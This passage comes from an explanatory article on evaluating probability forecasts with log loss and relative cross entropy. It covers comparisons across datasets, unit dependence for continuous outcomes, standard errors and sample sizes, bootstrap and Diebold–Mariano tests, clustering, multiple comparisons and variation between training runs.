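| Customer 1 of a marketing company | 0.1318 | 4.6% |
| Customer 2 of the same company | 0.0937 | 12.0% |

The method had its lowest log loss on Customer 2's data but its highest RCE, 36.7%, on Criteo's. Neither metric shows where the method came closest to the best achievable score, because that score is unknown for each dataset. The 36.7% is also not comparable with the 17% that Twitter's team got on Criteo data, because the two teams used different Criteo datasets, one about conversions after seeing an ad and the other about purchases after clicking on one.

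Percentage improvements in RCE are hard to compare across datasets because they depend on the baseline's score. For Customer 1, the method's RCE was 125% higher than logistic regression's, but its log loss was only 2.6% lower. On the Criteo data, the RCE improvement was smaller, at 81%, even though log loss was 20% lower. Tejera Vicente and colleagues point out that Customer 1's percentage is so large because logistic regression's RCE was only 2.1%.

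### Percentages or bits

Wheatcroft also argues that the number of bits gained is the most useful fact about log loss, and that a skill score hides it. An RCE of 10.1% is a gain of 0.073 bits per case at a 20% base rate, but only 0.014 bits at a 2% base rate. In the betting game described earlier, the first gain would turn one dollar into $159 over 100 bets, and the second into about $2.70.

He accepts that percentages suit some measures. A 25% improvement has a clear meaning when a forecaster's average error falls from 4 degrees to 3. But he argues that gaining a given share of the possible bits does not bring the same share of the possible value, so he recommends reporting the plain difference in log loss. This also avoids a bias that skill scores have in small samples.

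In a paper mainly about confidence bands for skill scores, Pohle and colleagues defend the scores by arguing that readers can easily understand a percentage improvement, while the size of an average score, or of a difference between two, usually means little to them. They suggest that a 10% gain over a simple benchmark might persuade an organisation to adopt a new method, while a 1% gain might not be worth the effort. They add that this depends on the application, and the advertising results show how much it can vary.

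Their argument is stronger for the Brier score than for log loss, because a difference in log loss already has a meaning in bits. But bits alone don't show how much uncertainty there was to remove. A gain of 0.073 bits removes about a tenth of it at a 20% base rate and about half at a 2% rate. When the naive predictor uses the test base rate p, readers who know that rate can convert one measure into the other:

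bits gained per case = (RCE/100) × H(p) / ln 2.

Wheatcroft's objection therefore applies mainly to a percentage published without its base rate.

### Continuous outcomes

Wheatcroft agrees with Pohle and colleagues that the ratio is unsuitable for log scores of continuous quantities, such as tomorrow's river level. A forecaster describes such a quantity with a *probability density*, a curve whose area over any range gives the probability of that range. The log score is minus the logarithm of the curve's height at the value that occurs. The height is a probability per unit of measurement, so it can exceed 1, which makes the log score negative.

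Suppose a river's level follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, and a model narrows this to 20 centimetres. Both forecasts are well calibrated. The table shows the results of applying the RCE formula to their expected log scores in different units.

| Unit | Reference score (nats) | Model's score (nats) | Difference (nats) | "RCE" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centimetres | 4.820 | 4.415 | 0.405 | 8.4% |
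| Feet | 1.403 | 0.998 | 0.405 | 28.9% |
| Metres | 0.215 | −0.190 | 0.405 | 188.6% |
| Kilometres | −6.693 | −7.098 | 0.405 | −6.1% |

The forecasts are the same in every row, but the percentage ranges from −6.1% to 188.6%. Changing the unit adds the same constant to both scores, so the difference between them stays the same while their ratio changes. There is also no perfect score, because a forecaster can lower the score without limit by drawing an ever narrower curve around the correct value.

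Pohle and colleagues attribute the problem to this missing end point. A skill score requires that a perfect forecast have a definite score, normally zero, and that the reference have a positive expected score. For continuous quantities, the *continuous ranked probability score* meets both conditions. It has the same unit as the quantity, so the unit cancels when one score is divided by another.

Log loss for yes-or-no events meets the conditions too. A probability has no unit, and because it can't exceed 1, the loss can't fall below zero. A perfect forecast scores zero. A flood forecaster computing RCE for whether a river will rise above 4 metres would get the same result with the threshold written as 400 centimetres.

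## How many forecasts are needed before a positive score can be trusted?

The model in the worked example has an RCE of 10.1%, but 100 cases are too few to show that it would beat the base rate on new ones. It would take about 420 independent cases to clearly distinguish a gain of this size from chance.

### The standard error of the gain

The model's gain in each case is the naive predictor's loss minus the model's loss. In nats, the gain is 1.099 for each of the 13 events with a 60% forecast, 0.118 for each of the 63 non-events with a 10% forecast, and −0.693 for each of the other 24 cases. The gains have an average of 0.0507 and a standard deviation of 0.530. The *standard error* estimates how much the average would vary between test sets of the same size. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases, or 0.530/10 = 0.053, so the average gain is slightly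 smaller than its standard error. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, from −0.053 to 0.155 nats, and therefore includes zero. A model with no real advantage would have an average gain of at least 0.0507 nats about one time in six.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so the gain would equal 1.96 standard errors with

n = (1.96 × 0.530 / 0.0507)² ≈ 420 cases.

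Even then, a model with a true gain of 0.0507 would pass the test only about half the time, because its measured gain is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. The model would need about 860 cases to have an 80% chance of passing.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives this paired formula for two models that answer the same questions. Pairing accounts for the fact that an unexpected event often raises both losses. Combining the separate standard errors of the two average losses would ignore this and give 0.082 instead of 0.053.

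The 100 cases leave little doubt that the model separates likely events from unlikely ones. If both groups had the same event rate, 13 or more of the 20 events would fall in the high-risk group only about once in 3,000 times. It is less clear whether the 60% forecasts are accurate enough for the model to beat a constant 20% forecast. If the true rate in that group were 34%, the model's expected gain over the constant forecast would be zero, and 13 events in 30 cases would not be unusual. The likelihood ratio of 159 found earlier is strong evidence against a 20% chance in every case, but it doesn't establish that the model's probabilities would score better than a constant 20% forecast on new cases.

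Better calibration would make the gain much easier to detect, but rare events make it harder. The last two rows of the table assume the forecasts are exactly right.

| Forecasts | Expected RCE | Cases for the gain to equal 1.96 standard errors | Cases for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 60% (the original model) | 10.1% | 420 | 860 |
| 10% and 43.3%, for the same groups | 13.5% | 110 | 230 |
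| 1% and 3%, equally often | 2.7% | 2,700 | 5,500 |

The 2,700 cases in the last row would include only about 54 events. *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, 2008) found that a few hundred forecasts are needed to establish skill for infrequent events.

### Why the ratio is biased

A skill score from a small test set also tends to be too low. Suppose two forecasters are equally good, but by luck one has a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 2. The skill score is 50% if the reference forecaster has the loss of 2, and −100% if it has the loss of 1. These average −25%, but the true skill is 0%.

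Wheatcroft derives the size of the bias for forecasts of a quantity, using squared error. Both forecasters miss the outcome by independent random errors from the same bell curve. Over N forecasts, the ratio of their average squared errors follows an F distribution, whose mean is N/(N − 2) when N is above 2. The expected skill score is therefore

1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2).

This is −25% for 10 forecasts, −2.0% for 100 and −0.2% for 1,000.

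Simulations tested skill scores based on log loss and the Brier score. For each event, they gave each of two forecasters a random probability between 0 and 1, then picked one of the two at random as the true probability. The forecasters were therefore equally good on average. The skill scores were biased under both measures, but the plain difference between the forecasters' losses showed no apparent bias.

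In the worked example, the bias is much smaller than the random error in the RCE, which is about 10 percentage points. A standard approximation gives a bias of about −0.3 points if the baseline is a constant 20%, and about −1.2 points if the baseline is the test rate, which has the advantage of being fitted to the test outcomes.

Wheatcroft recommends testing the difference in loss because it is unbiased. Testing the ratio the same way would too often favour the reference forecast. The difference always has the same sign as the RCE, so the evaluator can test it instead.

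### A bootstrap interval for RCE

Readers may still want an interval for the percentage itself, which has to allow for chance variation in both average losses. The *bootstrap* estimates this variation by repeatedly resampling the test cases. CAWCR's *Confidence intervals for verification scores* describes a version that works for any score. For RCE, the steps are:

1. Draw 100 cases at random from the 100 test cases, putting each one back before drawing the next. Keep each forecast with its outcome.
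2. Calculate the model's average loss and the naive predictor's average loss on the new sample, and from them the RCE. If the baseline is the test rate, recalculate that rate too.
3. Repeat the first two steps about 1,000 times.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

With a constant 20% baseline, the example's interval runs from roughly −12% to 29%. CAWCR suggests running the procedure twice and adding more resamples if the two intervals differ greatly. It also warns that these intervals can be too narrow when the method's assumptions fail.

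### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists usually compare forecasts with a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. It uses the differences in loss between two sets of forecasts and allows for correlation between forecasts made at different times. If someone forecasts a year ahead every month, for example, one surprise can worsen the scores of several forecasts in a row.

The evaluator first lists the differences in time order and calculates their average, d̄. The next step is to measure how strongly the differences vary together over time. Let γₖ be the covariance between differences that are k periods apart, so that γ₀ is their variance. For n forecasts made h periods ahead, the version in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) is

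DM = d̄ / √((γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁) / n).

For small samples, the evaluator then multiplies the result by a correction, which *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) gives as

√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n).

With 200 monthly forecasts made 12 months ahead, the correction lowers the statistic by about 6%. The evaluator then compares the corrected statistic to a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

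If the 100 cases in the example were forecasts made one period ahead, the only covariance in the formula would be γ₀. The corrected statistic would be 0.96, the same as the gain divided by its standard error and well below the 1.98 needed at the 5% level. If the forecasts were made two periods ahead and neighbouring differences had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would rise from 0.053 to 0.067. It would then take about 670 cases, instead of 420, for the same gain to be significant at the 5% level.

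The test can fail badly when events are rare. Suppose an event has a 1% chance each day, the naive predictor forecasts 1%, and a model always forecasts 0.1%. The model's expected RCE is −25%. But the event has an 8% chance of never happening in 250 days. The model would then have an RCE of 90%, and because it beat the naive predictor by the same amount every day, the standard error would be zero.

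*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) analyses this problem for prediction intervals and forecasts of extreme losses. Most days provide little evidence about which forecast is better, so the effective sample size is the number of days when the outcome falls outside a forecast. A 250-day test of a calibrated forecast of the worst 2.5% of losses has only about six such days. Coelho compared risk models for seven stock indices over 250-day windows. When the Diebold–Mariano test significantly favoured the less conservative model, the remaining days contradicted that ranking 18.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it favoured the more conservative one.

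Very large losses can also make a significance test unreliable. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) shows that if the differences in loss have infinite variance, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% can have an actual rate as high as 70%. Clipping the forecasts keeps the variance of log loss finite, but a few confident mistakes can still dominate the score on a small test set.

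### When cases are related

Forecasts for the same day or the same user contain less information than the same number of independent forecasts. A storm can make a weather model wrong in hundreds of towns at once, but the ordinary standard error is calculated as if each town were separate evidence.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for language model tests that ask several questions about the same passage. The formula multiplies the deviations from the average score for each pair of cases in the same group, then adds up these products. If the cases in a group always have the same score, each group counts as a single case. If their scores are uncorrelated, the clustered standard error is the same as the ordinary one.

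A shortcut shows how many more cases are necessary. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) multiplies the required number by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the average group size and ICC is the correlation between differences in the same group. If the cases in the example came from users with 10 cases each, and the correlation were 0.1, the multiplier would be 1.9 and the model would need about 800 cases instead of 420. Tiny correlations matter in large groups. On a language-model test with about 859 questions per subject, the median correlation was only 0.001, but the median multiplier was 1.88. For one pair of models it was 31.5, because most of the gap between them came from particular subjects.

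Similarly, the bootstrap needs to resample whole groups. CAWCR suggests treating a full map of forecasts as one block, or joining two or three successive maps if their errors are also related over time. This works only if the correlation spans far fewer blocks than there are in total. Coroneo and Iacone (2025) show in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* that the Diebold–Mariano test becomes less able to detect real differences as the dependence grows.

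### Many skill scores at once

Evaluators often report a skill score for each of several forecast horizons, places or types of event. If eight forecasts have no skill and their errors are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one of their 90% intervals will exclude zero.

Pohle and colleagues propose *simultaneous confidence bands*, which contain all the true skill scores at once with a chosen probability. They estimate each score's standard error with a bootstrap that resamples blocks of consecutive periods and recalculates every score each time. The simplest band uses the *Bonferroni* correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of scores. For eight scores at the 90% level, each interval extends 2.50 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.64. They also offer a narrower band that accounts for correlations between the scores, but recommend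 Bonferroni for time series because the estimated standard errors tend to be too small there.

The test of the method used quarterly forecasts of US economic growth, inflation and the federal funds rate from 1991 to 2019 (116 quarters). It compared a statistical model whose parameters could change over time with a reference model whose parameters were constant. Probability forecasts up to eight quarters ahead were scored with an extension of the continuous ranked probability score.

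The skill score was about 15% at the first horizon, with a band from 5.6% to 23.8%. It was positive at all eight horizons, but statistically significant only up to the third quarter. Allowing for dependence over time roughly doubled the width of the separate intervals, and the simultaneous bands were considerably wider still. Combining all eight horizons gave a skill score of 6.2%, with an interval from −2.3% to 14.7%. An evaluator who saw only the eight positive scores would have been too confident in the longer-horizon forecasts.

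The method can also produce bands for RCE on yes-or-no events. To compare two models, though, an evaluator should test the difference between their losses. Pohle and colleagues point out that two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is significant.

### Variation between training runs

The standard errors above are for a single trained model. Training the same neural network again usually produces a different model, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. A larger test set doesn't reduce this variation, so one good run is weak evidence that a training method is better.

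Fan, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration-then-Calculation*, measured how much log loss varies between training runs on Avazu, a public dataset of ad clicks. They trained a model 60 times with all its inputs and 60 times without six informative ones, using the same 8 million examples each time. Removing the six inputs raised the average log loss from 0.37347 to 0.37408. That gap of 0.00061 is only slightly larger than the full model's standard deviation between runs, which was 0.00058. Comparing one run of each version identified the better version only 81.8% of the time.

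That standard deviation is about 0.16% of the log loss, larger than the 0.096% improvement reported in *Let Training Guide Selection*. The variation may be smaller in commercial systems trained on more data, but measuring it takes more than one run.

One solution is to average several runs. If the results follow a bell curve, averaging eight runs of each version would identify the better one about 99% of the time, but it would take eight times as much training. Fan and colleagues propose a measure that needs less computation, *calibrated log loss*. They use a tenth of the test data to find a constant shift, on the log-odds scale, that makes the average forecast match the observed click rate. They then apply the shift and calculate log loss on the remaining test data.

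The shift removes random variation in the forecasts' overall level. This variation is large because developers often train click models on the data only once. The shift cut the full model's standard deviation to 0.00038 and raised the accuracy of single-run comparisons from 81.8% to 88.8%. For two network designs that were harder to tell apart, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 72.0%.

Like Twitter's NRCE, calibrated log loss doesn't penalize errors in the average forecast. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show the benefit of a training method that mainly improves calibration. It would probably have missed much of the improvement in click probabilities that Twitter's team reported in 2019.
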